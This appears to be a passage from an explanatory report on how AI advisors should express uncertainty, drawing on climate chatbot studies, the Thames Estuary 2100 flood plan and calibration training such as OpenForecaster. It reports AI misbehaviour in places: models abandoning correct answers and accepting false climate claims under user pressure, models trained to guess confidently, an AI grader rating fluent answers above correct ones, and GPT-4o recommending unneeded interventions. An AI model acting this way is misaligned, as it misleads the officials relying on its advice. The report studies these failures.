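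Answers also vary from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on simple facts and on contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, with one chatbot no longer giving a coherent answer at all.

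Several chatbots also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. A user could catch this out-of-scope confidence in minutes by checking a government website. An assistant that overlooks the difference between England and Scotland may well overlook the difference between San Francisco and the mayor's city, which the mayor can't look up on a website.

### Giving way under pressure

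A well-chosen phrase or probability is of little use if the assistant drops it when the user objects. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study by UNESCO and University College London, tested whether assistants do this. The two institutions presented it at the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026.

According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a study of up to 33 models found that the best ones did well on textbook facts but less well on questions that required more judgment.

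| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions, best models | 88–96% |
| Does this evidence support or contradict a claim? Best models | 71–77% |
| Do two climate policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects? Average | 33.8% |

Guessing would score 33.3% on the last task, which had three possible answers. Officials need answers to this kind of question because governments rarely adopt one climate policy at a time. Accuracy also differed by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili.

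Researchers challenged 15 models on answers they had got right, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. Some models accepted the false claim that CO2 is not the main driver of climate change.

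About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first challenge. If about a third of the correct answers changed in total, the first objection overturned roughly 26% of all correct answers (0.33 × 0.8), which is far too many for an objection that contained no evidence.

An assistant shouldn't ignore objections, because a user may know something it doesn't. How much an objection should lower its confidence depends on how confident it was. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. An assistant that was 95% sure should go from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 19 to 3, or 86%. An assistant that was 70% sure should drop to 44%. But if a mayor objects to every unwelcome answer, right or wrong, the objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong, and neither assistant should change its confidence.

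User pressure is probably more likely to change an assistant's policy forecasts than its statements of textbook facts. The assistant is less sure of the forecasts, and no reference book can show that it was wrong to change them. Thornhill Verma (2026), in *AI chatbots drop climate facts under pressure*, warns that people who ask chatbots about climate promises will often get back what they already think. A minister who favours a policy could persuade an assistant to raise its estimated chance of success from 30% to 60%, then cite the higher number.

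Evaluators don't have to wait twenty years to measure whether an AI advisor's probability shifts when a user objects. In one conversation, they can ask for a probability, reply "I don't think that's right" and ask again. In another, they can object that the answer seems too low. If the advisor lowers its probability in the first conversation and raises it in the second, at least one of the changes was unjustified.

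### A number, a word or both

The strongest argument against giving a number for a claim about 2046 comes from the IPCC's own rules. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to be only as precise as their knowledge allows. The table applies their levels to the mayor's rent cap.

| What the authors know | What they should state | Example for the rent cap |
|---|---|---|
| The effect could go either way | The evidence, the agreement, and what the direction depends on | Average rent across the city in 2046 |
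| The direction, but not the size | Confidence, and why the opposite is not expected | Fewer rental homes, if landlords may convert them |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Tenants still at the same address after five years |
| A probability or a full distribution | The probability or distribution, if confidence in it is high | Hardly any twenty-year effect |

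Under these rules, an assistant should not give "73%" as the probability that rental homes will be lost by 2046. The second digit implies that the assistant can tell 73% from 68%, but nobody has graded its forecasts over that long a period. A civil servant may also copy the number into a briefing without its caveats. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete understanding of the system, and that later estimates can stay anchored to earlier ones. OpenAI's 2025 default against giving percentages avoids these problems.

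But an official given only the words "very likely" will probably still act on a number, something like 70%, without the assistant knowing it. Under the Brier score, misstating a belief adds the square of the error to the expected penalty. Rounding to the nearest ten moves a probability by at most five points, which adds at most 0.0025. Reading 90% as 70% adds 0.04, sixteen times as much. Rounding therefore removes most of the harm of false precision but leaves most of the harm of vague words. It is a bad idea only near 0 and 100%, where a difference like that between 1% and 5% can change the decision.

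Rounding doesn't tell the official how firm the number is, so the assistant also needs something like the IPCC's second scale. "Medium confidence" would mean little to most mayors, and a plain description of the evidence would be better. The assistant could also say how far new information might move the estimate, as with the bent coin:

> I think there's about a 70% chance that there will be fewer homes for rent in 2046 than there would have been without the cap. The direction of the effect has reasonable support, because landlords in several cities sold or converted their buildings. The 70% is my own judgment, since nobody has tracked the effects of a cap like yours for twenty years. A ban on conversions could lower the chance to 50%. I can't say whether the average rent will be higher or lower, because covered tenants would pay less and newcomers would pay more.

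The answer gives the word and the number together, which helped readers in Budescu's research, but it gives no probability for the average rent. A forecaster could object that every belief implies some probability, so the assistant is hiding one. An evaluator testing the assistant's calibration would be right to object, and should insist on a number. But the mayor could easily take "50%" for the result of a calculation, and describing the two opposing effects is more useful because the mayor can influence both.

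Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and the IPCC's 2021 report states that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. An assistant that adds "probably" to that statement misinforms the official about the climate and makes it harder for the official to interpret "probably" in a claim about rental homes.

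## The Thames flood plan: deciding now what to watch and when to act

An advisor could describe the uncertainty about sea-level rise perfectly and still not know how high to build a flood wall. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, faced this problem in London. In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the agency decided what to measure, what to build when the measurements reach certain values, and how early to start, instead of settling on one design for the century.

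### Slow to build, hard to forecast

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London, closes to keep out storm tides from the North Sea. A catastrophic flood in 1953 created pressure to build it, officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened it in 1984 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

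Forecasts of sea level rise varied too widely for planners to settle on one design. Carbon Brief cites Met Office modelling from 2012 that put the rise in the estuary this century at 20 to 90 cm. Building for 90 cm could waste billions of pounds, but if the planners built for only 20 cm, the defences could fail to protect more than a million people. If they waited to see which forecast was right, they might find out too late to build anything.

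Engineers had already misjudged the rise once. According to AP-PLAT's *Thames Barrier to Prevent Flood Damage in United Kingdom*, they designed the barrier to last until 2030 even if the sea rose 8 mm a year. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea had risen by an average of 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) had concluded that the defences had more spare capacity than anyone had realised and would not need major changes until about 2070. If London had committed in 2000 to building a new barrier by 2030, it would have spent the money decades early.

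### Fixed heights and movable dates

Planners call the method adaptive pathways. They began by listing options, and the 2012 plan had four: improve the existing system, add marshes to store flood water, build a new barrier, or build one with locks so that boats can pass while the gates are shut.

They then worked out the water level at which each part of the system would stop giving enough protection. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for the walls downstream of the barrier. These walls must be 30 or 60 cm higher, depending on the place, when a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year would exceed 5.24 metres above the national reference level at Southend-on-Sea.

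The planners linked the options into sequences called pathways, because one defence can delay the need for the next. In the current version, London could raise its walls, upgrade the present barrier by 2070, and add a second set of gates and locks by 2120. It could also build a new barrier further downstream and add the locks there. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* follows such sequences to 2300. At some point the city would need pumps to drain the river while the barrier is shut. Later it might have to close the barrier permanently and pump out the Thames's entire flow.

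Planners watch signposts to know when to take the next step. A signpost is a quantity with a preset value at which they will change the plan. The Environment Agency tracks ten groups of indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, and the number of people and homes at risk. Some have explicit limits, such as an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

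At a review, the agency can move the deadlines or, if the projections have changed a lot, switch to another pathway. It does not change the heights. If the sea rises faster than expected, a wall that needs raising by another 50 cm still needs raising by that much, but sooner.

### How long a decision can wait

Suppose a defence will fail once the sea has risen another 0.8 metres. The decision to replace it falls due in

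remaining rise / rate of rise − building time

years. If building takes 30 years and the sea rises 8 mm a year, the defence lasts 100 years and the decision falls due in year 70. At 16 mm a year, the defence lasts 50 years and the decision falls due in year 20. Doubling the rate halves the life of the defence but removes 50 of the 70 years available for deciding. If building takes 45 years instead, the dates become year 55 and year 5.

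The same arithmetic shows why a single water level can be a poor signpost. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, the planners should decide when 24 cm of the margin is left, because the sea will rise that much during construction. At 16 mm a year, they should decide when 48 cm is left. If they still wait until 24 cm is left, the new defence will be finished 15 years too late.

Acceleration makes this harder. Suppose the sea now rises 4 mm a year and the rate grows by 0.2 mm every year. The 0.8 metres would last 200 years at today's rate, but only about 72 with the acceleration. A planner who recalculated every year from the latest rate, and decided when 30 years seemed to be left, would decide in year 46 and finish almost five years too late. Tide gauges alone are therefore not enough, and the Environment Agency sets its deadlines from projections.

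### What the ten-year update changed

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the plan's first full revision. The table combines this account with dates from the monitoring review and the current plan.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
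| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream walls matter because they hold back ordinary high tides, while the barrier is for storm tides. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides come close to the top of the walls, and the barrier has to close for them too. Above about 50 closures a year, engineers have too little time to maintain it. Higher walls let the agency leave the gates open more often. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates future closures thousands of ways, allowing for tides, storm surges and river flow. It helped the agency set these deadlines.

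In 2021 the Environment Agency found that the sea had risen at a rate similar to its original projection. The agency gave two reasons for bringing the upstream deadline forward anyway: it had adopted the highest official scenario for sea-level rise, and it now measured the change in spring tides from a higher starting level. In the highest scenario, the sea at Southend rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of 10.5 mm a year, or almost three times the rate measured since 1990. The agency chose this scenario because a fast rise would put so many people and so much property at risk.

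That is a cautious choice. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports that a Met Office and University of Bristol study projected a sea level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The deadlines could well move back again.

The agency also learned that it needed more time to prepare. It now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades, up from five, and it moved the choice of barrier to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It originally favoured two options, but it kept all the options open after a new economic review found their costs and benefits much closer together.

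In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates are closing more often than anticipated, and The Greenwich Wire reports that officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. Because building takes 30 years, a barrier due in 2070 requires a decision by 2040, the present deadline. One due in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one due in 2050 required it by 2020, before the plan's last update. The agency replied that it was "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or a replacement. Raising the upstream walls sooner might extend the barrier's life by some years, because it would close less often.

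### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

*Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* lists deep uncertainty about extreme water levels, long-lived decisions and high, unrecoverable costs as reasons for the London approach. Uncertainty is deep when experts can't agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on a model for producing them. A central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates work can make a smaller change, but a flood barrier gives no protection when only half of it is built.

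In an invented town, planners can build a low wall, a wall with foundations strong enough that they can raise it later, or a high barrier. The costs include flood damage.

| Choice | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Expected cost at a 5% chance of a fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £2 billion | £30 billion | £3.4 billion | £18 billion |
| Wall that can be raised | £4 billion | £14 billion | £4.5 billion | £2 billion |
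| High barrier | £12 billion | £12 billion | £12 billion | £10 billion |

Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best choice for that future. If the sea rises fast, the low wall costs £30 billion and the high barrier £12 billion, so the regret for choosing the low wall is £18 billion.

If the 5% estimate is right, the low wall has the lowest expected cost. A planner who wants to do tolerably well in either future would instead build the wall that can be raised, because it is never more than £2 billion worse than the best choice. If the sea rises slowly, the planner will have spent that extra £2 billion to be able to decide later.

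An economist could object that anyone who rejects the low wall must think a fast rise fairly likely, and should admit it. This objection leads to a better question, which is whether the chance of a fast rise is above 11%, the point at which the two walls have equal expected costs. Experts who can't agree whether the chance is 15% or 40% may still agree that it is above 11%, and then both methods favor the wall that can be raised. If their estimates range from 3% to 30%, comparing expected costs can't settle which wall to build.

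Choosing by regret, like planning for the worst case on interest rates, depends on which futures the planners include. Suppose they add a collapse of the ice sheets, in which the three choices cost £60, £45 and £30 billion. The largest regrets become £30, £15 and £10 billion, so this method would select the high barrier even if the collapse were very unlikely. The Bristol study included a "reasonable worst-case scenario" of more than 15 metres of sea-level rise by 2300. An assistant that recommends the choice with the least regret should therefore say which futures it considered and which it left out.

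### Delay, noise and neglect

An official who doesn't want to spend money could use all this as an excuse to wait. Waiting makes sense only if the planners expect to learn something before the decision is due that could change their choice. The London planners do expect to learn such things. Better measurements of the rise would help, and the option of storing flood water on marshes depends on whether tide forecasts become more reliable.

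Waiting also has a disadvantage, because the Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The agency's search areas for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at one site and 7 at the other, in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

Noise in the yearly closure counts is a more serious problem. The barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, which equals the agency's limit, but the limit applies to the yearly average. Carbon Brief reported that 38 of the 43 closures by 18 February that winter were for river flooding after heavy rain, and only five were for tides. It also described a steady increase over the decades, from four closures in the 1980s to more than 100 between 2000 and early 2014, but in 2021 the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in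 yearly closures.

Both can be true, because a real trend can take years to stand out from year-to-year variation. Suppose closures average six a year with a standard deviation of 10, and the average then doubles to 12. Even a planner who knew the old average exactly would need about 11 years of new data before the increase of six was twice its standard error. That is a long time to wait before starting a project that takes 30 years to build.

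The planners can reduce the noise by counting tidal closures separately. They can also demand less evidence for cheap steps than for expensive ones. A weak signal justifies reserving land, which the agency can later release, but not spending £20 billion.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may see the signal and do nothing. Much of the work is the responsibility of riverbank owners, and the agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) counts more than 3,000 riverbank owners with flood defences along the Thames. In London the agency can repair a neglected wall and bill the owner under an act of 1879, but elsewhere on the estuary it has no express power to force owners to do maintenance. ICE members discussed with agency staff whether new legislation would be necessary.

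So far the agency has done its reviews and brought deadlines forward when the evidence justified it, which is more than many plans achieve. *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* calls the plan "world leading". But changing a deadline is easy, and no government has yet had to pay for a barrier in response to a signpost. A trigger would be harder to ignore if a law or budget specified who must respond publicly and by when.

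### A first step and a way back

An assistant can give policy advice in the same form. It recommends a first step, says what would show that the step was wrong and when, and warns of anything that the official can't undo. For the mayor considering a rent cap on 10,000 homes, that might look like this:

> I'd start with a three-year cap on rent increases for current tenants and exempt new buildings. I expect it to help tenants stay, but I could be wrong about how landlords will react. Each year, I'd compare the share of covered homes that leave the rental market with the share of similar homes outside the cap that do. If the covered share is higher by one percentage point or more, I'd restrict conversions or loosen the cap. You should have a usable figure after two years, but I'd start counting now because you'll need to know what was normal before the cap. Even if you let the cap expire,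 you can't easily get back homes that owners have sold or demolished. Two years of figures also won't be enough to judge how the cap affects rents across the city.

The one-point threshold is based on the assumption that San Francisco's 15% loss of rental housing built up evenly over about 15 years, which is a rough guess. For 10,000 homes, it means 100 extra losses a year, enough to notice if the comparison buildings are similar. The mayor could reasonably choose a different threshold, but it is important to choose it before the cap starts, because by year two everyone involved will have a reason to call the losses acceptable.

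The expiry date makes the first step easier to reverse, but it also makes the trial a worse test of a permanent cap. A landlord who expects the cap to end in three years may wait it out rather than stop renting, so a city that then made the cap permanent could lose far more rental homes than the trial suggested. The same doubt applies to the evidence from Catalonia's law, which lasted 18 months. The assistant should mention this if the mayor plans to use the trial to justify a permanent cap.

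Evaluators can also use the threshold to grade the assistant's forecasts early. For example, the assistant could estimate a 25% chance that it will be crossed by year two.

### The temptation to do something

Sometimes the right first step is to wait, and language models may recommend waiting too rarely. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the records of 800 Open University students. For each student, the model could recommend a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter course load or no action. Eight weeks into the course, it recommended action for 73% of them. By Atkinson's standard, only 30% needed it, so at least 43% of the students would have received help they didn't need.

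The standard is open to question because Atkinson wrote the rule for who needed help and based it on the students' final results, which GPT-4o couldn't see. An advisor who doesn't know who will pass may sensibly send a reminder to some students who would have passed without one. Atkinson also works for a company, Verificate, and the paper promotes a different kind of system, a small model trained on the rule itself, which naturally matched the rule much better than GPT-4o did.

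Two other results are more useful for policy advice. When Atkinson changed the instructions to discourage unnecessary action, GPT-4o recommended too little action. When a language model graded the answers, it rated fluent recommendations above correct ones, including confident explanations of why a student needed a call that was unnecessary under the rule. A developer who relied on such a grader could train an assistant to propose unnecessary measures.

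GPT-4o dates from 2024, but three of the four newer models in the beer game with typhoon warnings also overreacted. The simulated mayor in the epidemic study, whose instructions favoured keeping the city open, did too little. Whether a model errs towards doing too much or too little probably depends on the question as well as the model. For example, "What should we do about rents?" implies that the city should do something.

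An evaluator could test for this with two versions of the case in which a flood defence has 0.8 metres left and takes 30 years to replace. In the first, the sea rises 8 mm a year, it is year 10, and the town can keep measuring for decades. In the second, the sea rises 16 mm a year, it is year 25, and the decision is five years overdue. An assistant that gives the same advice in both cases, whether to build or to wait, has ignored the numbers.

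## OpenForecaster: training a model to state calibrated forecasts

When an assistant tells the mayor there is a 70% chance of losing rental homes, that number is useful only if claims given a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time. In December 2025, a team in Tübingen, Germany, trained a small model called OpenForecaster to state such probabilities for news events. Ordinary training tends to make models less calibrated.

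### Why guessing pays

Students who don't know an exam answer usually guess, because a blank earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are in the same position. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who pick the version with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

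Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *q* of being right then expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *q* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's ranking of answers in the 2025 Model Spec left the size of the penalty open, and this formula supplies it once someone has chosen *t*.

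In an early attempt to train a model on this rule, the model behaved the same whatever target its instructions contained. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to GRPO, the training method from the interest-rate section that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO normally takes each answer's difference from the average reward and divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the answers are right. With a target of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a target of 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, right answers count as +1 and wrong ones as −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that mistakes are worse when the target is 0.9.

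He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, because the huge penalties made training unstable. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the instructions, though its accuracy was still short of the 90% target. On obscure facts it was far too confident, and its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target.

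### Adding a Brier score to the reward

A mayor would usually rather hear "70%" than "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence *q*. The reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing and loses nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

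*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so the model scores best by stating that chance. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't raise its score by replacing a good answer with an absurd one and giving it zero confidence.

Some other proper scoring rules would let a model score better by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence than by answering honestly. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If this replaced the Brier penalty, a model that is 50% sure would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points for an honest answer and 0 for the absurd one. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

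Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. The table gives the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Error on the kind of question it practised | Error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
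| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row got 63% of the practised questions right, so its calibration error of 0.37 is the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. On the other question sets, its training made calibration worse than no training, which supports the argument about guessing. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the error on practised questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other sets it roughly halved the untrained model's error, but the remaining 0.21 is seven times the error on practised questions.

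The reward mattered more than the instructions. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on the practised questions only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Fifty thousand questions from old news

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this approach to build OpenForecaster. Developers can have a model forecast events that happened after its training text ends, such as those in last year's news, and check the forecasts immediately. Waiting for new events to happen would make feedback too slow.

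The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, and about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, and another checked them. One of the project's questions was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

Most earlier training questions came from prediction markets and had yes-or-no answers. A model with bad reasoning gets about half of these right by luck, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister.

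| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 744,963 |
| Clear, about the future, and answered by the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Questions that give away the answer rewritten or removed | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers removed | 62,279 |
| Answer known only after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions originally contained their own answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

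For many of the questions, the model also received up to five passages from a news archive, all published at least a month before the answer was due. Such passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across several models.

### The trouble with "Unknown"

When Chandak and colleagues used Damani's reward unchanged, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1² = 0.01, barely more than the 0 points for "Unknown", so training did little to encourage the model to look for a better guess.

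The researchers added another point for each right answer. The same guess was then worth 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual confidence. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score stayed about as good. Rewarding only right answers produced worse Brier scores than giving every answer a confidence of zero.

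One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. Midway through training it still predicted South Korea, with 60% confidence, and later it predicted China, with 30%. All three forecasts were wrong, but the penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09 as the model's confidence dropped. An importer who relied on the last forecast would have known to prepare for tariffs on other countries.

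### A small model against larger ones

The main test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets not used in training. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly. On the score that combines accuracy and confidence, it did better than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Some larger models answered more questions correctly, so part of OpenForecaster's advantage came from assigning lower confidence to answers that were likely to be wrong. On 86 questions from an outside test, FutureX, it was the most accurate model by a wide margin. But on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better.

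The models OpenForecaster was compared with are now far behind the best ones, so the comparison supports the training method more than it supports consulting OpenForecaster itself.

Calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, which cover obscure facts, graduate-level science and a range of academic subjects. The model seems to have learned something general about when it makes mistakes. But the training didn't teach everything a policy advisor needs, since about 65% of the answers are names of people or places. The training data also excluded numerical answers, so it couldn't correct the absurdly high upper estimates that capable models gave for epidemics.

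### Grading forecasts for 2028 today

Evaluators can partly test a forecast before the outcome is known by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules for this, three of which are easy to apply to a rent cap.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | If a cap has a 60% chance of passing, it has a 40% chance of not passing |
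| An event can't be more likely than something it implies | Passing by 2030 can't be more likely than passing by 2040 |
| The chance of two events is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first | If a cap has a 60% chance of passing, and would then have a 70% chance of reducing rental homes, the chance of both is 42% |

Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks the rules by calculating how much money a gambler could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election. For each party, a gambler could sell the forecaster a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

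Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions about mid-2024, whose answers they knew. Models that broke the rules less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including those on conditional probabilities, but for others it was weak. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. They suggest that the link with accuracy will hold over these longer periods, but nobody can confirm this until those questions resolve.

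Consistent forecasts can all be wrong. Suppose an advisor makes these four forecasts about a city, and the city then adopts a cap and loses rental homes.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city adopts a cap | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The city does not adopt a cap | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Rental homes decline, if it adopts one | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The city adopts a cap and rental homes decline | 1% | Yes | 0.98 |

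The forecasts obey every consistency rule. An advisor who said 50% each time would break one, since half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, but would score 0.25 on all four. The consistent advisor might have been unlucky in one city. If the same thing happened in many cities, its theory of housing would be wrong, and no consistency check would have revealed the error.

Training a model to be consistent doesn't solve this either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent with each other. Its answers followed the rules they had optimized for more closely, but not other consistency rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore a surrogate outcome that can lose its value once someone trains a model on it.

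OpenForecaster wasn't trained on the rules, and its results on them are mixed. The main text reports that violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results show declines of 15% and 4%. After training, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite was further from 100% than before.

### How back-tests flatter a model

Back-testing means testing a model on past events that it supposedly doesn't know about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), by a team that partly overlaps with OpenForecaster's, describes several ways this can go wrong.

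The choice of questions can give away the answers. One earlier benchmark used only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could be settled that early. At least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions had settled early, and at least 10% of another's were trivial for the same reason. The problem is worse for slow policies. If an evaluator takes questions from 2020 about whether something will happen by 2040 and keeps those with known answers in 2026, nearly every answer will be yes, and a model that always predicts change will score very well.

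Later information also leaks in through search engines. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19. Models can also contain information about events after their official cutoff date. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information after October 2023, but when its instructions mentioned a November cutoff, it described that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

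Even without leaks, a good score may not reflect forecasting skill. A model can copy predictions that people have posted on forecasting sites, or it can gamble. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on whether there will be a recession, which has a 50% chance. A model that gives 50% each time scores 0.25 (lower is better). A model that always gives 0% or 100%, as if it knew whether the recession would happen, scores either 0 or 1. That is worse on average, but it gives the model an even chance of topping the ranking. Long-run policy forecasts often share an assumption, so a good score on a hundred of them may reflect one lucky guess.

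Chandak and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using monthly archives instead of a search engine and testing the model on events after its release. But they still wrote their questions after the fact. One question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on exchange visitors. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the wording reveals that someone will make the demand. A mayor's question about 2046 will not contain such clues about what happens.

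### From weeks to decades

The newest evidence suggests that calibration often gets worse at longer horizons. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast 7, 30 and 60 days ahead. In the usual method, a model reads all the evidence and gives a forecast. In LEAP, the model rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports each outcome, and a formula combines these ratings with a starting probability. As the evidence became less direct, the usual forecasts stayed confident while LEAP's became more cautious. LEAP was less overconfident, and the gap grew from 13.3 to 23.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not test horizons beyond 60 days.

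*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of medical records. The model's calibration error generally grew with the number of steps it predicted from its own earlier predictions.

One exception is a statistical method for forecasting US inflation in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026). It was clearly miscalibrated one month ahead, but the evidence of miscalibration weakened at longer horizons. Some of the tests at three months or more had too few observations to support firm conclusions, so a method can look well calibrated at those horizons only because data is scarce.

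Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested forecasts from one to 126 trading days ahead. The model they trained scored 56 on horizons up to ten days and 52 on longer ones, while GLM-5.3 scored 49 and 57. GLM-5.3 may have done better on longer horizons because information about the outcomes had leaked into its training data. It and the other leading models came out between June and August 2026, after every outcome in the first test period, and their scores fell by 15 to 45 points between the first period and the last. Guo and colleagues' model, built on a model released before the test began, lost only two or three points. The test also included only stock movements that the evidence at the time seemed to support. With all 412 candidates from the last period included, their model's score fell from 54 to 35.

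OpenForecaster's scores declined each month from May to August 2025. The decline is a poor measure of the effect of a longer horizon, because the model could read news published up to a month before each question resolved.

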